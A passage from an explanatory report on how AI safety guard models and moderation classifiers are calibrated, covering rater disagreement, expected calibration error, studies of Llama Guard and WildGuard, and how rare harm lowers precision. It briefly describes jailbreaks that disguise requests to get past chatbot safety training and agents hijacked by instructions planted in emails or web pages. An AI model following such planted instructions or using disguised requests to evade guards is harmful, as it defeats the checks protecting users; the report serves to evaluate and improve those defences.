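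The event also changed without notice. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, which made sense as slurs and coded language evolved, but it did not let users request an earlier version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies a drop from roughly 20,000 to 10,000. The toxicity ranking of the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, also changed when Pozzobon and colleagues scored the models' outputs with the newer version.

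The number of texts scoring above a cut-off can halve when many scores near the cut-off move a little, so the figure does not mean that Perspective's scores changed greatly for half the texts. But the texts had not changed, and public opinion of them had surely not moved that far in a few years, so at least one of the two versions must have been well off in estimating the share of readers who would find a text toxic.

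Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to check either version. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare them with other measurements. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service carries the same risk, because developers normally call it by the name "omni-moderation-latest" and OpenAI may change the model behind that name. OpenAI's information sheet also lists a dated version, which developers can request if they want stable scores. Hartmann and colleagues also say that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that nobody has comparable evidence about its closed competitors.

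### Whose judgement the score predicts

For all three providers, the score predicts whether a person reading a text would judge that it breaks a rule, belongs in a category or is toxic. It does not predict real-world outcomes, and readers can disagree about the same text.

In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, all five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. One comment told its target that somebody else had at least served, while the target sat online all day making memes "like a little lunatic". Two raters called it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. If a score is meant to give the share of readers who find a comment toxic, the correct score for this one is 0.6 when "toxic" means at least moderately toxic and 0.8 when it means at least slightly toxic.

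The differences between raters are partly systematic. Holding other traits constant, Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important as for people who called it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. People who had witnessed others being targeted had lower odds, by a factor of 0.78. For example, if a participant who isn't LGBTQ+ has a 30% chance of rating a comment as toxic, an otherwise identical LGBTQ+ participant has a chance of about 41%. Jigsaw's researchers reached a similar result, and Perspective API's research page lists a study in which raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they judged comments about identity.

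"The share of readers who would find this toxic" is incomplete unless it specifies which readers. The same comment could correctly receive a 0.3 on one website and a 0.41 on another. Hartmann and colleagues similarly criticize Jigsaw for not documenting who its raters were. When Perspective flags African-American English more often than other English, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is the choice of raters, their instructions or the texts they saw.

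Raters in the survey agreed less on categories than on whether a comment was toxic. When they called a comment toxic, they also chose labels such as insult, threat or identity attack. Of the comments that all five raters found toxic, only 0.4% got exactly the same labels from all five. The median kappa for the labels was 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can therefore all find a text toxic without agreeing on its category, which matters for services that return one score per category.

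These figures come from members of the public who judged isolated comments by their own idea of toxicity. Trained raters with a written policy should agree more often, since the policy answers many questions that the survey left to individual judgment. They still disagree, which is why the ShieldGemma team needed majority verdicts. The boundaries of a category like "dangerous content" are open to interpretation, so careful raters will disagree about some texts even with a long policy.

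### Two meanings of 0.6

Suppose two prompts to the chat service both score 0.6. One is a cruel joke about a politician's illness, and 60% of trained raters would say that it breaks the harassment rule. The other uses slang that was rare in the guard model's training data. Any rater would know whether it asks for drugs, but the model assigns only a 60% probability that it does. The score reflects disagreement among raters for the joke and the model's own uncertainty for the slang.

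Calibration cannot separate the two cases. If the operator collects many prompts like the joke and shows each to one rater, 60% come back as violations. Many prompts like the slang message also come back as violations 60% of the time. The difference appears when more than one rater looks at each prompt:

| Share of prompts for which... | Raters split 60 to 40 | Raters agree, model in doubt |
|---|---|---|
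| one rater marks a violation | 60% | 60% |
| two raters give different verdicts | 48% | 0% |
| at least two of three raters mark a violation | 65% | 60% |
| most of a very large panel marks a violation | 100% | 60% |

Let θ be the share of all qualified raters who would mark a given prompt as a violation. The chance that one rater marks a violation is the average of θ, which is 0.6 in both columns. The chance that two raters differ is the average of 2θ(1 − θ). For the joke, θ is 0.6, so this chance is 0.48. For each slang prompt, θ is either 0 or 1, so the chance is 0. An operator can test for this difference by having two raters judge every prompt in a sample that scored about 0.6 and counting the disagreements. A rate near 48% means that people disagree about the prompts themselves, and a rate near zero means that the guard model lacks information. Most real streams will fall between the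 two, since some texts are contested and others are hard for the model.

In the last rows of the table, the correct score for the joke depends on the event. It is 0.6 for one rater's verdict, 0.65 for the majority of three raters, and 1 for the majority of a very large panel. Perspective's training labels preserved splits among raters, whereas majority verdicts do not, so a guard model trained on majority verdicts could correctly give the joke a higher score. Two services can therefore give the joke different scores and both be calibrated, each for its own event.

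The two cases also call for different responses from the operator. A human reviewer can settle the slang prompt quickly, and a guard model that saw more of the conversation might too. Sending the joke to a reviewer only adds one more vote, and if that reviewer calls it a violation, another would disagree four times in ten. More training data of the same kind won't justify a score closer to 0 or 1 either. The operator has to decide the service's rule on such jokes and write it into the policy.

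Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to report how much people agree instead of how confident the model is. Such a score would show that people disagree about the joke. To produce it, developers need separate judgments from several raters on each training text.

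## How miscalibration is measured and how large it is

Once operators know which event a score refers to, they can measure calibration by comparing the scores on a sample of texts with a rater's verdict on each one. Researchers usually summarize the result as one percentage, the expected calibration error (ECE). Published values for guard models on a single test set range from under 2% to almost 70%. The spread comes partly from the guards and partly from the test sets and the way ECE adds up errors.

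### Bins, the reliability diagram and ECE

Calibration concerns all the texts that share a score, but a guard model may give no two texts the same score. Researchers therefore group texts with similar values into bins. They usually bin by confidence, which is the probability that the guard gives to its own verdict. If the threshold between "safe" and "unsafe" is 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.97 is judged "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.97, and a prompt that scores 0.03 is judged "safe" with the same confidence. Confidence therefore never falls below 0.5.

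For each bin, the researcher computes the average confidence and the accuracy, meaning the share of verdicts that match the raters'. A reliability diagram shows one bar per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If the guard is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. If a bar's top is below the diagonal, the guard was overconfident, because it was right less often than its confidence implied, and if the top is above, it was underconfident.

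ECE is the average gap between the bars and the diagonal, with each bin counted in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, N is the total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The 1,000 prompts that raters marked for the chat service can serve as an example, with a few more invented figures:

| Confidence | Prompts | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of prompts |
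|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 30 | 0.60 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0030 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 920 | 0.97 | 897 | 0.975 | 0.005 | 0.0046 |

The last column adds up to 0.0086, so the ECE is about 0.9%. Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor calibration, and by that standard this guard is very well calibrated.

Real studies use more bins. Liu and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal parts, though the confidence in a two-way verdict can fall only in the upper eight. The choice of bins can change the result, so Hu computed ECE twice, once with bins of equal width and once with bins that held equal numbers of texts. The models ranked in the same order both times.

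The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless text. A prompt scored 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total if it is a violation and 0.9025 if it is harmless. Lower is better. The Brier score also depends on how well the guard separates the two classes. If half the texts are violations, a guard that always returns 0.5 has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25. Because the Brier score varies with the base rate, a low value means little until the researcher compares it with what a constant score would get on the same texts.

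### Missed harm and false alarms in one bin

The chat service's ECE is 0.9%, even though only 68% of its blocked prompts were violations. The ECE is low because its top bin combines the 59 prompts that scored 0.9 or above with 861 prompts that scored 0.1 or below, since both groups have a confidence of at least 0.9.

Suppose the 59 blocked prompts scored 0.95 on average. If the scores were calibrated, about 56 of them would be violations, but raters found 40, which is 16 fewer. The other 861 prompts in the top bin had an average confidence of about 0.971, so about 836 of their verdicts should have been correct, and raters found 857, which is 21 more. ECE uses only the bin's totals, so the two errors nearly cancel. Splitting the top bin by verdict raises its contribution from 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points. Even then, the 27-point gap among blocked prompts adds little to ECE, because those prompts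 are only 6% of the traffic.

Hu measured the same effect in general-purpose language models that acted as moderators, using about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the lowest ECE at 12.7%, but it also missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any of the others. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B erred the other way, flagging 85% of the benign items. Its ECE was 3.0% on the harmful items and 73.0% on the benign ones.

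ECE's other weakness appears when violations are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 break the policy, a base rate of 0.1%. A guard that labels every prompt "safe" with 99.9% confidence puts them all in one bin. Its accuracy is also 99.9%, so its ECE is zero, the lowest possible value, even though it catches no violations.

Published results include a less extreme example. ToxicChat is a test set of 2,853 prompts from an online chatbot demo, 362 of them toxic. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 53% of the toxic prompts, yet its ECE on the set was 11.0%, its second-lowest on any set of prompts. Most of the prompts were harmless and Llama Guard rarely flagged those, so its misses had little effect on the ECE.

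### The baseline study

Most later work on the calibration of guard models starts from a study by Liu and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested nine open guard models on twelve public datasets. All nine guards can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts. Seven datasets supplied prompts, four supplied responses, and one supplied both prompts rewritten to get past safety measures and the chatbots' answers to them. Because the guards' policies have different categories, they compared only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe".

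The lowest average ECE of any guard was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. A single guard's ECE could also vary greatly between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests meant to elicit harmful answers.

### Test sets that contain only harmful prompts

Two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts) and the HarmBench set (239 prompts), contain only prompts labeled unsafe, so they cannot be used to test calibration. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on mixed traffic, and 90 of the 100 prompts that it scores 0.9 are violations. If a researcher keeps only the violations, the remaining 90 prompts have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 1, so the guard appears to be off by 10 points. A guard that returned 1 for every text would get a perfect ECE on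 either set.

On a harmful-only set, ECE mostly measures how strongly a guard leans towards "unsafe". In one attempted repair, Liu and colleagues corrected for WildGuard's tendency to classify an empty message as safe, which raised all its scores. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two harmful-only sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's mixed set.

Leaving the two sets out changes the ranking. The second column below gives the published averages, and the third averages the published values for the other five sets:

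| Guard model | Average ECE, all seven prompt sets | Average ECE, five mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.1% |

Without the two sets on which a guard scores well by flagging everything, Aegis-Guard-Permissive replaces WildGuard in first place, and the gap between the best and worst guards shrinks from 14 points to 5. Every guard still has an average ECE above 15%, so the general finding holds. But WildGuard's 14.4% is low in large part because of those two sets. MD-Judge's 11.4% does not have this problem because the response sets all contain both classes.

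High ECE values on harmful-only sets may not come from overconfidence alone. If a guard is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the ECE then cannot exceed the error rate. Llama Guard missed 49.8% of the HarmBench prompts but had an ECE of 68.1%, so at least 18 points of its ECE must come from underconfidence. By the same arithmetic, its average confidence on the prompts it correctly flagged was at most 64%.

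The content of the set also matters. The HarmBench prompts include requests for copyrighted text. A guard whose written policy has no rule on copyright is marked wrong for each one it lets through, even though it applied its own policy correctly.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt rewritten to get past a chatbot's safety training, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or adding a string of odd characters. On jailbreak prompts, the six guards that Liu and colleagues tested had ECEs between 34.9% and 69.3%. Each guard had a lower ECE on the chatbots' responses to the same prompts, between 12.1% and 30.8%, because a harmful answer usually still looks harmful even when the request was disguised.

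WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the jailbreak prompts, 34.9%, and an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Liu and colleagues rightly take this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still have unreliable scores. Most of WildGuard's calibration error came from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of prompts, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The other 21 or more points must come from correct verdicts in which WildGuard had too little confidence.

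At a threshold of 0.5, WildGuard would catch most of the attacks. But its correct verdicts on these prompts had an average confidence of at most 75%, so more than a third of them must have been below the chat service's threshold of 0.9. The service would answer those prompts even though WildGuard had correctly classed them as unsafe. An operator who knew only that guard models tend to be overconfident might raise the threshold, which would let more attacks through.

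### Responses from different chatbots

Liu and colleagues also measured ECE separately for each chatbot that responded to the jailbreaks. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's answers to 37.3% on Koala's. A guard's scores may therefore mean something different after an operator replaces the chatbot behind a service.

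Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples inflate ECE, which is why Hu pools the test sets. For example, a perfectly calibrated guard might judge 33 responses, with 11 in each of three bins whose true accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90%. Chance alone would make the observed accuracy in a bin miss the true one by about 10 points on average, so the guard's ECE would be around 10%. Differences of a few points between chatbots are therefore not meaningful, though chance is unlikely to explain the 39-point difference between Llama 2 and Solar.

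Liu and colleagues favor the explanation that some guards were trained on responses from only one chatbot. WildGuard and two guards from the HarmBench project were trained on a more varied mix, and their average ECE over the ten chatbots was 19% to 20%, compared with 25% to 32% for the Llama Guard and Aegis models. But the HarmBench developers had tuned their two guards on the same responses used to measure ECE here, which gave those guards an advantage. MD-Judge, which is not part of that comparison, had an average of 21% and the narrowest range of all.

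ECE also depends partly on how hard the responses are to judge. In a further test with GPT-4, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0%. The jailbreaks had mostly failed, so GPT-4 produced plain refusals that any guard can recognise. Low ECE on those responses is weak evidence of how the same guards would handle an answer that partly complies.

### Probes with one word and with an empty response

To look for causes of miscalibration, Liu and colleagues gave the guards inputs with almost no content. As noted earlier, the guards scored a single space very differently, and the word "unsafe" changed Llama Guard's score, which are both signs of bias towards particular label words. The word had less effect on some other guards. WildGuard's probability of "safe" fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%, and Llama Guard 3's from 90.5% to 53.1%. Liu and colleagues write that the word makes many guards confidently predict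 "unsafe", but only two of the six, Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Permissive, changed their verdict. Aegis-Guard-Defensive had already called the blank message unsafe.

The second probe concerned responses. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced each chatbot response with a single space, and asked three versions of Llama Guard whether the response was safe. An empty response cannot harm anyone, so the probability of "safe" should have been close to 100% in every case. These were the averages:

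| Guard model | After a safe prompt | After an unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The guards were largely scoring the prompt when they should have been scoring the response, and the newest version did so most. This can give operators false alarms in a common situation, when a user asks for something forbidden, the chatbot refuses, and the guard scores the refusal as a violation. The probe uses an extreme input, though, and a written refusal gives a guard more information than a space does.

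### LLaDA-Guard and its competitors

The main calibration result of 2026 for text guards comes from *Safety Reconstructed*, which compared LLaDA-Guard with twelve versions of existing guard models on seven test sets. These are some of the averages, where the last column is the area under the precision-recall curve on the six sets that contain both classes:

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Ranking (AUPRC) |
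|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.927 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.873 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.941 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has the worst ECE of these four. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, by a modest margin, because it has no very bad result on any set. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven sets, and on OpenAI's moderation prompts its 16.0% was more than twice Llama Guard 3's 7.1%.

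One of the seven sets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. A guard that always returned 0 would get a perfect ECE on it, the opposite bias to a harmful-only set. Without PHTest, the averages are 7.7% for LLaDA-Guard, 8.8% for WildGuard and 12.2% for Qwen3Guard, and their order stays the same.

*Safety Reconstructed* also introduces an overconfident error rate, the share of all test items that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. This is closer than ECE to what operators worry about, because a confident mistake passes any reasonable threshold. LLaDA-Guard is low on both measures, Qwen3Guard is much higher on both, and the other strong classifiers are worse than LLaDA-Guard on at least one. Like ECE, the overconfident error rate has the weakness of combining missed harm with false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, the guard that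 always answers "safe" would have an overconfident error rate of only 0.1%.

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 appear in both this study and the earlier one, with three of the same test sets, so their results should be close. They are not:

| Guard model and test set | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, OpenAI prompts | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
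| WildGuard, XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI prompts | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% |

The later values are lower in every row, often by about half. The two teams may have used different numbers of bins, input templates or ways of reading the label probabilities, so an ECE of 8.8% in one paper and 14.4% in another is not evidence that guards have improved. The ranking of the guards can also change. Hu found WildGuard better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 (9.2% against 15.5%) on six sets with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, although WildGuard's training data included data from one of those sets.

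### Scores without a middle

ResponseGuard, the guard for text and images that returns a score without writing reasoning, had the lowest average ECE in these studies. Na measured it at 4.3%, or 1.5% after a simple recalibration. ResponseGuard still got 17.2% of its verdicts wrong, but its low ECE means that its confidence was lower on the kinds of items where it was often wrong. When Na set aside the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%.

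Na gave no ECE for the reasoning guard in the same comparison, but it can be estimated. Nearly all of that guard's scores were 0 or 1, and if a guard's confidence is always 1, every text falls into the top bin and the ECE equals the error rate. The two guards classified responses about equally well, so if the reasoning guard was also wrong about 17% of the time, its ECE was about 17%.

The reasoning guard's loss of about nine tenths of its recall at a 1% false positive rate matters because many services need to keep false positives near that level. Blocking even a few percent of harmless prompts annoys many users. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) had already found a similar loss in *Reasoning's Razor*. They ran a safety classifier based on Llama 3 on nine test sets, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. At a 1% false positive rate, average recall was 40.0% without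 reasoning and 13.8% with it.

The averages at the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 did not show this. With reasoning, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of safe ones, or 153 in every 1,000. Most of those false alarms had scores close to 1. To reduce them to 10 in 1,000, the 1% limit, an operator would have to place the threshold inside that cluster of high scores, which also contains most of the correctly flagged texts. Relaxing the limit to 5% raised recall only to 46.0%. On two of the nine sets, recall at the 1% limit was zero.

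Chegini and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to the reasoning itself. They stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one safe prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%, and the average over all the false alarms also rose steadily. Na, by contrast, suspects that the verdict is mostly settled before the reasoning begins. The averaged curves are weaker evidence than they look, because false alarms by definition end with high scores and so will tend to show a rise. The comparison with and without reasoning doesn't have this flaw, and it shows more mid-range scores when the reasoning is absent.

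ECE can also be lower for the less useful score. Hu asked six general-purpose models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the answers with the confidence calculated from label probabilities. For all six, the stated confidence had the lower ECE but was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. OLMo-2-7B's ECE fell from 12.7% to 4.0%. Chegini and colleagues found that with stated confidence, recall at a 1% false positive rate was zero on several datasets. An operator who picked the score with the lower ECE could end up with one that catches nothing at the threshold the service needs.

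## How the base rate of harm changes what a score means

The ECE figures in the previous section come from test sets in which harmful texts are common, but violations may make up 1% or less of the messages a chat service receives. A score calibrated on a test set where half the texts are harmful overstates the chance of a violation on such a service, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error.

### Moving a score to another base rate

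Suppose a guard model returns only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. Its developer tests it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and the model gives 0.9 to 900 of the harmful texts and 100 of the harmless ones. Of the 1,000 texts that scored 0.9, 900 are harmful, so the score is calibrated on this test set.

The chat service now runs the guard on 100,000 prompts, of which 1,000 break the policy. If the guard scores both kinds of text as it did in the test, it gives a score of 0.9 to 900 of the violating prompts and to 9,900 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of these 10,800 prompts are violations, or 8.3%. The guard is still wrong about one harmless text in ten, but there are now 99 harmless texts for every harmful one.

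The general rule is easiest to write in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9, and a probability of 1% means odds of 1/99. In this form, Bayes' rule is

odds after seeing the score = prior odds × (share of harmful texts with this score / share of harmless texts with this score)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For a score of 0.9 it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. It depends only on how the guard treats each class, so it is the same in the developer's test and on the chat service. Dividing the equation for the service by the equation for the test set therefore removes it, leaving

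new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In the test set, the prior odds were 1. On the service they are 1/99, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9/99, or 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. Its last column gives the score a text needs for a 90% chance of being a violation.

| Base rate on the service | Prior odds | What a score of 0.9 means | Score that means 90% |
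|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 50% | 0.988 |
| 1% | 1/99 | 8.3% | 0.9989 |
| 0.1% | 1/999 | 0.9% | 0.9999 |

At a base rate of 1%, an operator who wants to block only prompts that are at least 90% likely to be violations has to distinguish a score of 0.9989 from one of 0.99. Many of an overconfident guard's mistakes have scores in this range.

The correction shifts every text's logit gap by the same amount, so the order of the texts and the AUC don't change. Moving from a base rate of 50% to 1% lowers the gap by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, and moving from 50% to 0.1% lowers it by 6.9. The correction can also raise the gap. In a queue of user-reported texts, perhaps 80% break the policy. The prior odds are then 4, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 36, or a probability of 97%.

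ECE would not reveal the problem. The two-score guard always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time at any base rate, so its ECE is zero even on the service, where eleven of every twelve prompts it flags are harmless.

### The base rate behind a guard model's scores

To the extent that a guard model is calibrated, its scores match frequencies in its training data or in the data its developer used to adjust the scores. Developers include a much higher share of harmful texts in those data than real traffic contains, because random sampling would yield too few. If one prompt in a thousand breaks the policy, raters would have to read about 3.5 million random prompts to find 3,500 violations.

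Some developers publish the mix of safe and unsafe examples in their training data. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Its training set has 3,500 safe and 3,500 unsafe examples. The 811,897 training texts in *DT-Guard* (2026) are 55.4% safe, 39.1% unsafe and 5.5% borderline, close to the developers' target ratio. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) describe a Polish-language classifier trained on 6,885 texts, of which about 45% were harmful or potentially unsafe. They chose this balance to keep harmless texts from dominating.

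Excluding borderline texts, 41% of DT-Guard's training mix is unsafe. On a service where only 1% of texts are unsafe, a score of 0.9 calibrated to that mix would mean roughly an 11% chance that the text is unsafe.

A classifier that scores several categories has a separate base rate for each one. Bielik Guard scores five. Hate made up 14.4% of its training texts and crime 4.5%, counting a text when at least 60% of the annotators placed it in the category. If each category makes up 0.1% of a service's prompts, a score of 0.9 that was calibrated on the training data corresponds to about a 5% probability of hate, but about a 16% probability of crime. The crime figure is higher because crime was rarer in training, so it takes stronger evidence to bring a crime score up to 0.9. These percentages are approximate because Wróbel and colleagues trained the model on the share of annotators who chose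 a category, not on yes-or-no labels.

Operators rarely get the base rate with the score. OpenAI has not said which texts it used to calibrate its moderation scores, so developers cannot apply the formula to them without labelling their own texts. If Perspective's scores were calibrated on the half-toxic set of comments that Jigsaw used to normalise them, a comment scoring 0.9 would have only a 50% chance of being toxic in a comment section where one comment in ten is toxic.

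LLaDA-Guard, which compares how probable a text is under each label, makes the correction easier. Its raw score s is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and contains no base rate, so an operator can add the logarithm of the service's own prior odds of harm and convert the sum to a probability. At a base rate of 1%, an s of 4 then gives a 36% probability of harm, compared with 98.2% without the correction.

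### Precision when violations are rare

Most operators act on a flag rather than on an exact score, so they need the same calculation for all flagged texts together. The result is the precision:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all texts that are violations and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and get flagged. This is Bayes' rule with the flag as the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate.

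In the earlier tally of 1,000 prompts, recall was 80% and the false positive rate 2%, so the likelihood ratio was 40. At that service's base rate of 5%, precision was 68%. The same guard's precision would be 29% at a base rate of 1%, and 3.8% at 0.1%.

Many developers would be glad to have a guard that catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of harmless texts. On 100,000 prompts it would do the following:

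| Base rate | Violations | Violations flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, use the same rates for a hypothetical system that protects people from impersonators on video calls. They calculate that, at a base rate of 0.1%, interrupting only 0.1% of legitimate interactions instead of 1% would raise precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1% if the system still interrupted 1% of legitimate interactions. When harm is rare, a developer who wants better precision should work on the false positive rate.

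On real user prompts, Wróbel and colleagues' smaller model had a precision of 77.65% and a false positive rate of 0.63%, while HerBERT-PL-Guard, a rival of the same size, had a precision of 31.55% and a false positive rate of 4.70%. These figures imply that both models caught about 2.2 violations for every 100 harmless prompts, so nearly all of the difference in precision came from false alarms. They also imply that violations made up at least 2% of those prompts, compared with 45% of the training data.

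Tuning a classifier on texts that are nearly all harmful causes a similar problem. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, set thresholds for their Polish classifier on a benchmark in which 97% of the texts concern crime. With those thresholds, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. A program that flags everything as crime and ignores the other categories still gets an F1 score of 0.910 on that benchmark, computed over all categories together.

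### How rare harmful messages are in practice

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A user who writes about suicidal thoughts does not necessarily break any rule, and the right response is usually support rather than blocking. But a classifier that looks for such messages has the same base-rate problem as a guard model.

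With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a classifier looking for the 0.05% would have 4.3% precision, or about 22 false alarms for every correct flag. For half of its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.045%. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

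The base rate also depends on whether the operator counts messages, conversations or users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs. An operator who scores whole conversations or accounts therefore needs a different base rate from one who scores single messages.

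OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on them. If the messages a classifier is meant to detect make up 0.05% of traffic, and its false positive rate is also 0.05%, about half the messages it flags will be false alarms, even with perfect recall.

### Phishing pages at six base rates

Phishing researchers have measured how precision falls as the base rate falls. Phishing uses fake web pages to trick people into giving away passwords. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected pages over 17 months and split them by date into training and test data. Phishing pages made up 46% of their test set, and several earlier studies had used 50%. To better match real browsing, they built 975 smaller test sets with base rates between 0.05% and 5%, along with a full benchmark at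 24%.

They tested four detectors and reported each one's precision at the threshold where it caught 90% of the phishing pages. The table shows results for the best detector, a language model fine-tuned on the pages' addresses and code, and for a simple linear model. The "predicted" columns apply the prior-shift formula to the precision measured at 24%.

| Base rate | Fine-tuned model, measured | Predicted | Linear model, measured | Predicted |
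|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97.5% | | 89.6% | |
| 5% | 85.8% | 86.5% | 59.5% | 58.9% |
| 1% | 54.3% | 55.1% | 21.9% | 21.5% |
| 0.1% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.05% | 8.9% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The formula is within a percentage point of the measurements down to a base rate of 1%. Below that, the measured values are higher than the formula's, especially for the better model. The sets with the lowest base rates contain very few phishing pages, so the threshold that catches 90% of them varies a lot from set to set. Averaging precision over these sets probably inflates the result, because a lucky threshold raises precision by more than an unlucky one lowers it.

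At a 24% base rate, the two detectors' precision differs by 8 points, and either might look good enough to use. At a 1% base rate, more than half of the fine-tuned model's warnings are right, compared with about a fifth of the linear model's. Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results in the phishing literature to unrealistically high base rates.

The formula does well here partly because they drew the phishing pages for every set from a single pool, so the pages at a base rate of 0.1% are the same kind as those at 5%. The sets are harder to classify than ordinary browsing traffic, because the researchers removed some of the phishing pages that detectors recognised most easily and added genuine pages from the most imitated brands. Precision might be higher on everyday traffic with the same base rate.

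### Detectors of hijacked agents

An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions an attacker has planted there instead of its user's. Some security teams look for such hijackings in records of the agent's tool use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of detectors built for this purpose. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples across the evaluations, and none of the evaluations varied that share within its own tests.

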